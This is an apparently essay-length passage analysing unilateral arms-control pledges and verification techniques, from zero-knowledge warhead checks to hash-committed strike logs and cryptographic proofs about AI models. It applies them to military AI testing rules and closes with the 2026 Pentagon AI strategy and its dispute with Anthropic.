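Supporters cite President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Soviet newspapers printed his speech, Moscow stopped jamming Western broadcasts, and within two months the two countries had signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni noted that the steps were mostly symbolic. Both governments were also already preparing for talks, so the treaty might have followed anyway.

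Laboratory games give the theory some support. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold found that players cooperated more when their opponent announced friendly moves and then reliably made them, but the players risked very little.

Critics of GRIT argue that a rival can dismiss small steps as propaganda, and that large steps are dangerous if the rival exploits them. A hostile government may also conclude that its toughness produced the concession, and wait for another. Osgood's rule about retaliation limits the damage but doesn't make small steps more convincing.

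Rivals may doubt a commitment made unilaterally. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called the move propaganda and kept testing, arguing in part that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of its own tests. A state gives up little by pausing at such a moment, whether or not it means to keep the pause. In 1986 Moscow let American seismologists set up instruments near its main test site, which made secret tests harder to hide, but Washington still did not join. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

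### Biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, and over the next three years the country destroyed its entire stockpile but continued research on defences, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The government disclosed the policy, some of the reasons for it and a plan for carrying it out. These disclosures revealed little of military value because the weapons they described would soon be gone.

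Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was close to a purely unilateral commitment. The United States could already use nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and his advisers doubted that biological weapons were much use. Britain had apparently made the same choice in the late 1950s without telling anyone, which shows that a state can benefit from such a decision even if no other state knows about it.

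The Soviet Union did more or less the opposite. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates the decision to build a second, larger programme, which would use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and hardier, to between 1969 and 1971. A secret order in 1971 set up Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm. When the Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in April 1972, it was already breaking the treaty's most important provisions.

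Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry already thought biological weapons ineffective, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's announcement may have strengthened their case against the programme. The Soviet records remain secret, but Zilinskas infers that General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, responded by telling his colleagues that the Americans had lied and had moved the work to companies and universities.

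The United States gave the Soviet Union reasons to doubt its renunciation of biological weapons, even though the renunciation was real. In 1970 an American army journal ran a lead article on germs that might affect only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union an article like that would nearly always have had official approval, and Soviet officers probably assumed this one did too. The historian Raymond Garthoff has also described how American double agents fed Soviet intelligence false reports that a secret American programme had survived the renunciation.

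Better signalling might still have failed, because people with their own reasons for wanting a weapon will look for grounds to disbelieve a rival's restraint. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, wanted money for modern biology and found he could get it by stressing its military uses. Soviet commanders also liked to acquire whatever technology they thought the Americans had.

President Boris Yeltsin ordered the offensive programme to stop and admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials went back to calling it defensive. In PBS's *Plague War*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson nonetheless defends Nixon's decision. He believes that many more countries would have pursued such weapons if the United States had kept its own, and that Washington would have had no standing to ask them to stop. The first claim is hard to test, but the second doesn't depend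 on whether the Soviet Union believed Nixon.

### Short-range nuclear weapons in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for use in battle, off its surface ships and attack submarines. He said which types of weapon were covered and what would happen to each, but not how many there were or where they were stored. He invited Moscow to follow without waiting for a treaty.

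Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar promises, and neither side offered inspections. Bush's offer was believable partly because he had obvious reasons to make it. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, he wanted Soviet warheads collected and guarded, and he thought American warheads in Europe had lost most of their purpose. Gorbachev also feared losing control of his weapons, so both leaders were promising things they largely wanted to do. By May 1992, Russian forces had brought the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics back to Russia.

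The wording of each promise affected what outsiders could check later. A promise to destroy every nuclear artillery shell is broken if a single one turns up. In January 1992 Yeltsin promised to destroy a third of the tactical warheads for ships and half of those for air defence. Outsiders can't check those fractions without knowing the starting numbers, which Russia has never published.

Outside estimates put the Soviet tactical nuclear arsenal at between 12,000 and more than 20,000 warheads in 1991, and Russia's at between 1,000 and 2,000 in recent years. Most of the cuts therefore probably happened, although many of those warheads were ageing and Russia was short of money. American officials said in 2004 that Russia had kept most of its promises but not all of those about ground forces. Russia disagreed, and the two sides had no agreed procedure for settling the dispute.

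Each side also remained free to reverse its commitments. In late 2023 Congress ordered work on a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, the type of weapon Bush had removed from them. The United States didn't have to withdraw from any treaty to do this.

### Anti-satellite tests in 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, scattering more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris through orbits that other spacecraft use. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not conduct such tests. The promise revealed almost nothing about US capabilities, because the US Navy had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite with a missile. It also did not ban the missiles themselves, tests that destroy nothing, or wartime attacks on satellites.

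This pledge by the United States was credible in one respect, because other countries could detect a violation without inspectors. A destructive test leaves debris that their radars can track for years, so the chance of exposure is close to 100%.

Its rivals still didn't follow. By late 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including the United States and every member of the European Union. Russia, China and India, the only other countries that had destroyed satellites with missiles, had not. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China were among the nine that voted against it, and India abstained. Russia and China preferred their own draft treaty on weapons in space, and complained that the American text did nothing about existing weapons. A country that has already finished its tests gives up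 less by stopping, as the Reagan administration had said of Gorbachev.

In the three years after Harris spoke, no state destroyed a satellite with a missile. The pledge may be part of the reason, but states had carried out only four such tests in the previous 15 years or so. At that rate, three years without one would happen by chance nearly half the time.

The American declaration on military AI spread in a similar way. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) called the original version a good step and proposed working with close allies to win wider support. Violations are harder to detect in this case, however, because a state that skips a software test leaves no physical evidence such as debris.

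### Are unverified pledges worth having?

Sceptics of unverified pledges can cite the aftermath of 1969. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and used it as cover to build an arsenal. Zilinskas judges that the NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack with the germs it was developing. They might have prepared better if they had assumed that Moscow was cheating. Sceptics also argue that a pledge restrains the two sides unequally. A government with a free press and an independent parliament suffers for breaking its word, while one without them may not, so trusting both pledges equally favours the less accountable side.

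A false promise about AI safety can lead a rival that believes it to mistake accidents for deliberate acts. Suppose that a state's untested patrol aircraft cross a border ten times a year, nine times by mistake and once on orders, and that proper testing would cut the mistakes to one a year. A neighbour that believes a false claim of testing will put the chance that any given crossing was ordered at 50%, when it is really 10%, and so will be more likely to shoot. It should begin to doubt the claim after eight or nine crossings, but the danger is in the first few, before it has reason to.

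Defenders of pledges reply that nobody has to trust a pledge completely. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that arms control has never rested on blind trust. A state needs to judge that its rival sees some benefit in cooperating, and it can often tell from the rival's interests. The two leaders of 1991 easily met this condition. Egel and Vaynman also show that cheating doesn't always end cooperation. The Soviet Union broke two earlier arms treaties with a new missile and a large radar, yet the United States still negotiated the 1987 missile treaty with it.

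Pledges can also constrain the state that makes them. After Nixon's pledge, American officials had to destroy the weapons, and anyone who wanted to keep them had to argue against a public presidential order. This only works if the leadership means it. The Soviet signature on the 1972 convention did not restrain Smirnov's department, and mainly led it to hide its work more carefully.

The third benefit defenders claim is that unilateral commitments can lead to talks. The American renunciation helped make possible the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which has no inspections but still gives governments a rule to cite against new programmes. Because anyone can give diplomatic assurances, Patell and Guest regard them as weak evidence, though not worthless. Officials who repeat the same aims for years give a rival some information about their priorities, and regular contact lets the rival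 notice when those aims change. Patell and Guest expect such talk to help least when the stakes are highest.

Both sides are partly right, and which matters more depends on how the listener acts on the pledge. Bush would have destroyed many of his shells even if Gorbachev had kept silent, so a false reply would have done the United States limited harm. A state that stopped vaccinating its soldiers because others had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 would have taken a real risk. A rival's false pledge would do the hypothetical state limited harm if that state tests its own AI regardless of what the rival promises.

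A ministry that wants a rival to believe its testing rule should worry less about the wording than about who at home would catch it breaking the rule. It could ask parliament to make the rule law, and give an auditor the power to inspect any test centre without warning and report every waiver publicly. The rival could then read the law and count the waivers without learning any error rates. It would still have to judge whether the auditor was free to embarrass the minister, and the best evidence would be that the auditor had already done so.

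## Ways to prove compliance while hiding the rest

A rival that doubts a state's own auditors will want to check compliance itself. Diplomats and engineers have looked for ways to allow this without revealing everything, first for chemical plants and nuclear warheads and more recently for AI. The simplest way is to let inspectors in and cover whatever they don't need to see.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of any place on another member's territory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites this right as a precedent for AI. Because such a place may hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the convention gives the inspected state a right to *managed access*. The state may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers,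 and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may have the inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of opening all of them. If it keeps something hidden, it must make a reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way.

Showing inspectors only the relevant part of a weapon suits a commitment that is visible in the hardware, such as a hand-operated switch in the firing circuit of every armed drone. Suppose a rival's inspector picks ten drones at a base. Technicians cover the cameras, computers and aerials, open one panel, and connect a lamp in place of the weapon. The inspector then checks that the lamp lights only when somebody closes the switch. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes similar displays in nuclear arms control, where states had to show certain missiles to inspectors, or open roofs so that satellites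 could see them.

The inspector still learns roughly how many drones the base has, how big they are and how soldiers guard them. A sample of ten drones is also so small that if one drone in ten had no switch, the inspector would miss all of them about 35% of the time. A crew could also bypass the switches after the inspector left.

Managed access is much less effective for the targeting test, because tested and untested software look the same. The state could show its test logs with the conditions blacked out, but such logs would be easy to forge.

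No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, so there is no record of how managed access during one would work against a government with something to hide.

### Information barriers

An inspector who measures the radiation from a nuclear warhead can learn which isotopes it contains and how much of each. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), states treat this information as a military secret and fear that sharing it could weaken deterrence, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely thought to bar them from sharing it. Because inspectors can't forget what they have seen, engineers proposed an *information barrier*, a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

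The device may check for an agreed property, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare the item with a *template*, an object that the inspectors already accept as a genuine warhead. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), a template check must catch fakes, accept genuine items and avoid collecting sensitive information.

Both sides have to trust the device. The host, which owns the warhead, worries that the device might store or transmit the measurement. The inspector worries that it might show green whenever the host wants it to. If either side builds the device alone, the other has reason to distrust it. They could build many identical copies and let the inspector choose one at random for the measurement and take the others home to dismantle. But the copy that measured the warhead has held secret data, so the host won't let it leave,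 and the inspector can't examine it.

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that information barriers complicate inspections and are hard for either side to certify. They looked for a way to avoid measuring the secret information at all.

### A warhead check that never records the design

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston turned this idea from cryptography into a physical test in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Nature, 2014).

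The test sends a beam of neutrons through the warhead to a row of detectors. Each detector contains tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike. Dense parts of the warhead let fewer neutrons through, so the bubble counts would normally form a crude picture of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly exposes each detector to neutrons beforehand, choosing the amounts so that the earlier count plus the count it expects from the test adds up to the same total in every detector.

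Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,200 bubbles per detector. Behind a dense part of a genuine warhead, the beam would add 500 bubbles, so the host preloads that detector with 700. Behind a thinner part it would add 900, so the host preloads 300. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up at about 1,200, the count a detector with no preload would reach if nothing blocked the beam. The inspector could have predicted this result, so they learn only that the item matches. If the item is a fake and the beam adds 800 bubbles where the dense part should be, that detector shows 1,500.

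The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. A count typically varies by about its square root, which is 35 for a count of 1,200. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the 500 from the beam would vary, by about 22, and an inspector could work out the 500 from many readings. But the preload also comes from neutrons, so it varies too, and the total varies just as it would with no warhead there.

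A dishonest host could preload the detectors to match a fake. To guard against this, the inspector randomly assigns one set of detectors to the item under test and the other to the reference warhead. If the host has prepared one set for a fake, that set has a 50% chance of ending up behind the genuine warhead and giving the wrong total. After five rounds with fresh detectors, the host's chance of escaping detection is about 3%. Glaser (2015), in slides for a talk at Los Alamos, gives the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95%.

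Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate the odds that a cheating host escapes detection with larger batches of items. Suppose the host presents ten items, of which only the reference is real, and a mismatched set of detectors goes unnoticed 10% of the time. There is a 10% chance that the host's single honest set of detectors is paired with the reference, in which case the host escapes. In the other 90% of cases, it escapes one time in ten, so its total chance of escaping in one round is 19%.

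Cheating also exposes the host's secrets. When an item does not match the preload, the counts are no longer flat, and the inspector sees part of the design of either the item or the reference warhead. This should discourage cheating, but an honest host could also reveal design information if its warheads differ slightly from one another. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), which simulated a similar check with slower neutrons, says the effect of such differences still needs study. The method also depends on the reference warhead being real. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking it from a deployed missile that the inspector picks, since a state is unlikely to have armed its missiles with dummies.

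The experiment used blocks of aluminium and steel under a metal hood in place of a warhead. The researchers tested one matching arrangement and four altered ones, repeating each measurement ten times with seven detectors. The method confirmed items that were practically identical to the reference and detected those that differed significantly. But the researchers used only one angle and one neutron energy, so they demonstrated the principle, not a working inspection system.

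Other groups have since tried different versions. In one, developed at MIT, the host puts a foil of secret composition in the beam, so the inspector measures the foil and the warhead together and can't separate them. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* mentions an earlier demonstration of a check using such a foil, and a recent study by the China Institute of Atomic Energy that adds deep learning to the approach. American and Chinese laboratories are thus working on the same problem, which fits Bucknall and colleagues' view that verification research is among the safer subjects for rivals to share.

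### Sealing records now and opening a few later

Comparing software is much easier than comparing warheads. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. In a *hash commitment*, a state publishes the hash of a record today and releases the record later, so that anyone can check that nobody has altered it in between. If the record says only "system 4 passed", a rival can hash "system 4 passed" and "system 4 failed" and see which matches, so the state should add a long random number to the record before hashing it.

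Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered how to verify a proposed ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. They thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. Even if a state let inspectors read the software, it could load a different version after they left. They therefore proposed checking after each attack whether a person had controlled it.

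Under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record. A sealed device on the console, which they call a "glass box" and whose design is public, stores only the record's hash and the time of the attack command. A second glass box on the weapon stores the same hash and the time of firing. If the command came before the shot and the weapon holds the matching hash, the console and the weapon were in contact at the time. An international body collects the hashes, and the public does not see them.

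In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) adds that this body could ask for records months later, when they no longer matter to the fighting. It would choose them at random or because of a suspicion, for example when a weapon had reacted faster than a person could. He also suggests using the scheme without a treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes, so it suits a unilateral commitment.

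The invented state's rule requires an officer to study each nomination for at least 30 seconds. In one case, the software marks a truck, and the officer looks at the image for 41 seconds before approving the strike. The console seals the record and sends its hash to a neutral institute. After a year of 3,000 strikes, the institute picks 20 at random, and the state hands over those records. If officers had skipped the review in 10% of all cases, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one skipped review. If they had skipped it in 1%, the chance would be only 18%, and the institute would need nearly 300 records to raise it to 95%.

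Each record the state opens reveals something, such as how sharp the camera is and what the software recognises. Waiting a year before opening the records protects the battle plan, but the army may still be using the same camera. The state could hash each part of a record separately and open only the times and the officer's code. That would prove that somebody waited 41 seconds, but not that the image was clear enough to judge.

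A thief who stole a database of hashes could use the times stored with them to count the strikes, see when an offensive began and find the hours when few officers were on duty. Gubrud and Altmann say that the stolen database would contain only "strings of gibberish", but this is true only of the hashes. The state can hide what the times reveal, but each way of doing so makes checking harder.

| How the state sends its hashes | What a thief learns | What the checker loses |
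|---|---|---|
| One per strike, with the time | The number and timing of strikes | Nothing |
| One combined hash each evening | Almost nothing | Proof that nobody invented a record during the day |
| One every minute, nearly all for empty records | Almost nothing | Random checks, since only about one record in 175 concerns a strike |

With the last method, the institute would have to ask about particular minutes, perhaps because the rival had reported a strike at that time.

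A state can begin sealing records on its own, before any rival asks for proof. The software already exists, and Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. The state could hash its test logs this year and decide in five years whether to open any. But someone else must choose which logs to open, or the state will open only those that make it look careful.

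A hash proves that a record is unchanged, but the record may have been false from the start. For example, an officer could press the button on cue after the software had made the decision. Altmann acknowledges that the scheme still needs development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

### Testing a hidden model inside secure hardware

A rival can't tell from sealed logs whether a test was fair, because the state ran it. The two sides could run an agreed test together on software that the rival never sees. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools of this kind could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

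The invented state would encrypt its targeting software and load it into a processor with a *secure enclave*, an area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The rival would load encrypted test images. Inside the enclave, a test program that both sides had read would decrypt everything, count the wrong nominations and then erase its memory. The processor would release only "pass" or "fail" and the hash of the software it had tested. It would sign this result with a key built into the chip, so that the rival could confirm that the agreed program had run on a genuine processor.

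The running time may still suggest how large the software is, unless the state adds delays. Hiding the rival's images prevents the state's engineers from training the software on them in advance. But the rival could load 2,000 pictures of its own newest camouflage and learn from the result whether the camouflage works. If the rival could repeat the test with different pass marks, ten yes-or-no answers would narrow an unknown error rate to about a thousandth of its original range. It would be safer to have the state commit to its software first, then draw the images at random from a large pool that both sides had approved, and allow only one run per system.

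A chip is harder to trust than earlier verification devices because nobody can check billions of transistors by eye. The state holds the processor and probably has a good laboratory, so its rival may fear that the state has extracted the key and can sign whatever it likes. If a foreign company designed the chip, the state may fear a hidden way to read the software, much as Pakistan feared a hidden switch in American locks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that overseeing how a model runs may require new chips, or existing ones fitted with a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure.

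Another approach is to avoid relying on any one chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from June 2026, proposes devices that copy the traffic inside a data centre, so that an auditing environment can repeat some of the work and compare the results. Guards and sensors would protect the equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford survey, considers enclosures of different sizes, and a room might be enough for a single test. The rival could bring its own computer to a shielded room in the invented state. The state would load its software, both sides would see a single light turn green or red, and the state would then destroy the computer. The rival could trust the light because it had built the computer, and the state could trust the shielding because it had built the room. The state would still want to search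 the rival's engineers as they left.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* is more hopeful about software. It predicts that AI will speed up the writing of provably secure programs, and it argues that rivals need trustworthy software before they can verify selected facts about each other's weapons. A provably correct test program would remove one source of doubt, but both sides would still have to trust the chip it runs on.

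### Mathematical proofs about computations

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need to trust the chip. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains that many such systems first write the calculation as a long series of simple arithmetic steps. This is possible for AI because a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions. The prover commits to the hidden inputs and to the result of each step. The proof system encodes these values so that one false step would almost certainly show up when the checker tests random combinations of them. Added random numbers conceal the values from the checker.

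For the targeting test, the state would publish a hash of its software, then prove that the software with that hash gets fewer than 5% of the test images wrong. The rival could check the proof on its own computer, without sending an officer to the test centre.

Researchers have begun to build such proofs for large language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a method that lets an auditor confirm a model's score on a set of test texts without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The auditor sees the texts, the score and the model's declared architecture, or how its parts are arranged. A company may already have published its architecture, but an army might not want to reveal how its targeting software is built.

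Proofs of this kind also take a lot of computation to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the computation by checking a sample of paths through the network instead of the whole calculation. The basic method reveals the values along those paths, so a state would have to add a zero-knowledge layer to keep them secret. *Zero knowledge verification* (2026) estimates that a proof of concept could be ready for use within about 36 months and add less than 10% to the cost of training. The paper also lists thirteen unsolved problems, so the estimate may be optimistic.

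Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals the statement it proves. If the invented state proves that its error rate in fog is below 5%, the rival learns that the system works in fog. The state should therefore prove something modest, such as that its system passed a basic test that any careful army's software would pass.

### Letting the inspected state check the inspector

Most of these methods limit what the rival is meant to receive, but the state also needs to know what the rival actually received. Daley calls this requirement *filterability*. He argues that a monitoring channel should separate the fact of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told, instead of having to trust them.

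The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, had part of this property. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors, with the agreed resolution. The observed country could even insist on supplying the aircraft itself. (The United States and Russia have since left the treaty.)

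Some recent designs for AI could do the same for data. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system to protect users of commercial AI services. Before the service discloses anything derived from a user's data, it must record what it will disclose, and to whom, in a log in separate secure hardware, and wait for the log to confirm the entry. A defence ministry could use such a log to see everything that left a joint test. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes a simpler, early-stage design for data centres, in which a splitter on the outgoing cable gives both parties a copy of whatever leaves the building.

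A log records what information left, but not what an analyst can infer from it. Daley therefore wants engineers to measure how much a channel reveals when a rival asks repeated questions and combines the answers with other intelligence. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He doesn't think this shows that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state, and he regards filterability at that scale as a conjecture.

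He also recommends that independent teams try to defeat each method before governments rely on it. The teams would agree in advance on what a cheat might attempt, then publish their conclusions and margins of error while keeping the techniques secret. The invented state and its rival could start with software that neither cares about. For example, each could hide a fault in an old image classifier and see whether the other's test finds it, and what else the test reveals. This would take few resources and give both sides evidence about leaks before they risked any secrets.

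### What the methods can't reach

All of these methods apply only to systems the state presents. The invented state could let the rival test nine targeting systems and then field a tenth it had never mentioned. For large computing projects, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone set only a loose limit on hidden work. Its tighter limits require the inspector to re-run the declared work on its own hardware, and the paper notes that some of the measurements needed for this are missing. A small targeting program would use far too little power to stand out.

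Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, rely on routine inspections and national intelligence to reveal any hidden programme large enough to threaten other states. That seems reasonable for a fleet of autonomous aircraft but less so for a software update. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses six approaches to verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies it discusses do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise expects low-tech methods to be critical if states need verification soon.

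The system in the field may also differ from the one that passed the test. An inspector could request the hash of a drone's software and compare it with the hash from the test. But a drone running different software could store a copy of the tested version and use it to calculate the expected hash. The inspector would have to remove the drone's memory and read it in a sealed room, which few armies would allow during a war. If engineers update the software every week, the state must either repeat its 2,000 trials each time or admit that its soldiers use versions that haven't been fully tested. Publishing a hash for each new version would also show the rival how quickly the engineers respond to its tactics.

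Proof that a system passed a test is only as reassuring as the test. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat and accept. AI has no comparable measurement of whether a system will cause harm. Two governments could agree that a targeting system got 97% of its test images right and still disagree about whether it is safe to use near a border.

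Compliance with rules about human judgment is the hardest to prove. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to distinguish soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. A camera can show that an officer looked at a screen for 41 seconds, but not whether she was weighing the evidence or waiting for the time to pass. If she approved every target the software nominated for a month, that could mean either that she had stopped evaluating them or that the software chose targets well.

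A state could let inspectors confirm that a person has to turn a key to launch a nuclear weapon. This would reveal little, since every nuclear power would be expected to have some such arrangement. The inspection would not show how much that person relied on a computer program's warning.

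## Pressure to field military AI quickly

A state can prove that it follows its testing rule now and still drop the rule later if a rival starts fielding AI faster. A truly unilateral commitment would survive that pressure, but in peacetime even the state's own ministers may not know which of their rules would last. The best sign that a rule would last is probably that it makes the force better at fighting rather than only slowing it down.

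### Rules that help a force and rules that slow it

A rival's haste gives an army no reason to give up safety measures that help its own forces. Reliability tests are one such measure, because software that mistakes decoys for tanks wastes missiles and may kill the army's own people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which can identify and engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. An army also wants to prevent enemies from taking over its weapons or *spoofing* its systems, which means feeding them false signals, such as a fake satellite-navigation position.

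Other rules mainly cause delay or restrict what a force can do. Requiring human approval for each strike limits how many strikes a force can make, long trials delay a system's entry into service, and a state that bans a use gives up whatever that use would have achieved.

| Rule | What the force gains | What it gives up in a race | Would it last if the rival ignored it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reliability test | Fewer wasted shots and accidents | Days or weeks | Probably |
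| Protection against spoofing | Weapons that an enemy can't misdirect | Money and some time | Yes |
| Stop control | A way to end a mistaken attack | Little, unless drones must stay in radio contact | Yes, where the link works |
| A person approves each strike | Fewer wrong targets | Speed | Where there is time |
| Trials lasting months | Discovery of rare faults | Months of use | Doubtful in a war |
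| Banned use | Little, except in reputation | Whatever the use would have achieved | If commanders didn't want it anyway |

A rival's choices can turn a unilateral rule into one that a state keeps only if the rival does too. The invented state's 2,000 trials take 40 days. Suppose that each day of using a new targeting system is worth 1 unit, and that fielding it untested would cause 60 units of expected losses. The delay loses 40 units but testing prevents the loss of 60, so the army tests. If a rival rushes its own systems into service, each day might be worth 2 units. The delay would then lose 80 units, and the army would do better to skip testing. If the rival tests as well, a day may be worth only 1 unit again, and the army would go back to testing for as long as the rival does.

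The army could also run a shorter test. Suppose 500 trials would take 10 days and prevent 25 units of losses. If each day of delay adds 1 unit of losses, the full test is better, with a net gain of 20 units compared with 15 for the short test. At 2 units a day, the short test still gains 5 units, while the full test loses 20. Pressure is therefore more likely to shorten testing than to end it, and a rival that knows only the rule ("every system passes a test") wouldn't know the test had been shortened.

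### The Pentagon's case for speed

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, also called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Alignment* is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it want, so he is accepting that some systems will do things nobody intended.

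Hegseth also orders an end to "blockers", in a list that includes test and evaluation. He could mean obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts some testing requirements as blockers. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. On paper, it might be able to waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, but not the legal duty to tell Congress about waivers.

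The strategy calls for giving soldiers the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. The invented state's 40-day test would not fit within that deadline. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by reliability. This is slightly unfair because Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact", but the monthly reports on the strategy's seven leading projects are to focus on speed of deployment, and the public text sets no measure of reliability.

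Hegseth had already weakened the department's independent testers. In May 2025 he ordered cuts that roughly halved the office overseeing operational tests of weapons, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere. He could not abolish it because Congress created it by statute in 1983.

He also redefined "responsible AI", which under earlier policy meant principles such as reliability and the ability to switch a system off. The strategy's section of that name bars models with ideological "tuning" and requires models without supplier restrictions on lawful military use. Officials are to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The older principles may survive, but a foreign reader can't tell which still apply.

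A later naval strategy repeats the judgment about speed and alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy calls for AI on warships and with Marine units that keeps working when an enemy cuts communications. It also proposes an "AI War Council" to approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance. Planning these changes now is sensible if the rules will have to change anyway, but it means the peacetime rules are a poor guide to what the navy would do in a war.

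A rival can learn far more about intended capabilities from the Pentagon's strategy than from Directive 3000.09. The strategy names a project to develop AI-enabled swarm tactics and another for AI agents that help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Details are in a classified annex, but officials who worry that safety rules expose their plans have announced those plans in a strategy for fielding AI quickly.

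There is a reasonable case for fielding military AI quickly. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* recounts that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has argued that the department historically used too little AI. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes a Chinese system in which the state steers civilian AI into the armed forces through special projects, competitions and contracts. Washington can't direct its companies this way, so it hopes to learn faster and replace failed systems sooner. Quick replacement can also make military AI safer, as long as the failures happen in exercises.

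### A supplier's limits on military use

The sharpest dispute over a limit on military AI has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

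Anthropic's reason for the limit on weapons was largely reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not reliably carry out autonomous killing, and that the limits came from knowing the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Seen this way, the limit helps a force, much as a manufacturer's maximum load helps a crane operator. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting in February 2026, but said no supplier would have a veto over the department.

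When Anthropic refused to give way, Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk" under two laws in early March. On 27 August, the California court struck down one of the designations. It found that the department had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the law behind that designation concerned sabotage by an adversary. It also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model already in military use, or see what the military asked the model.

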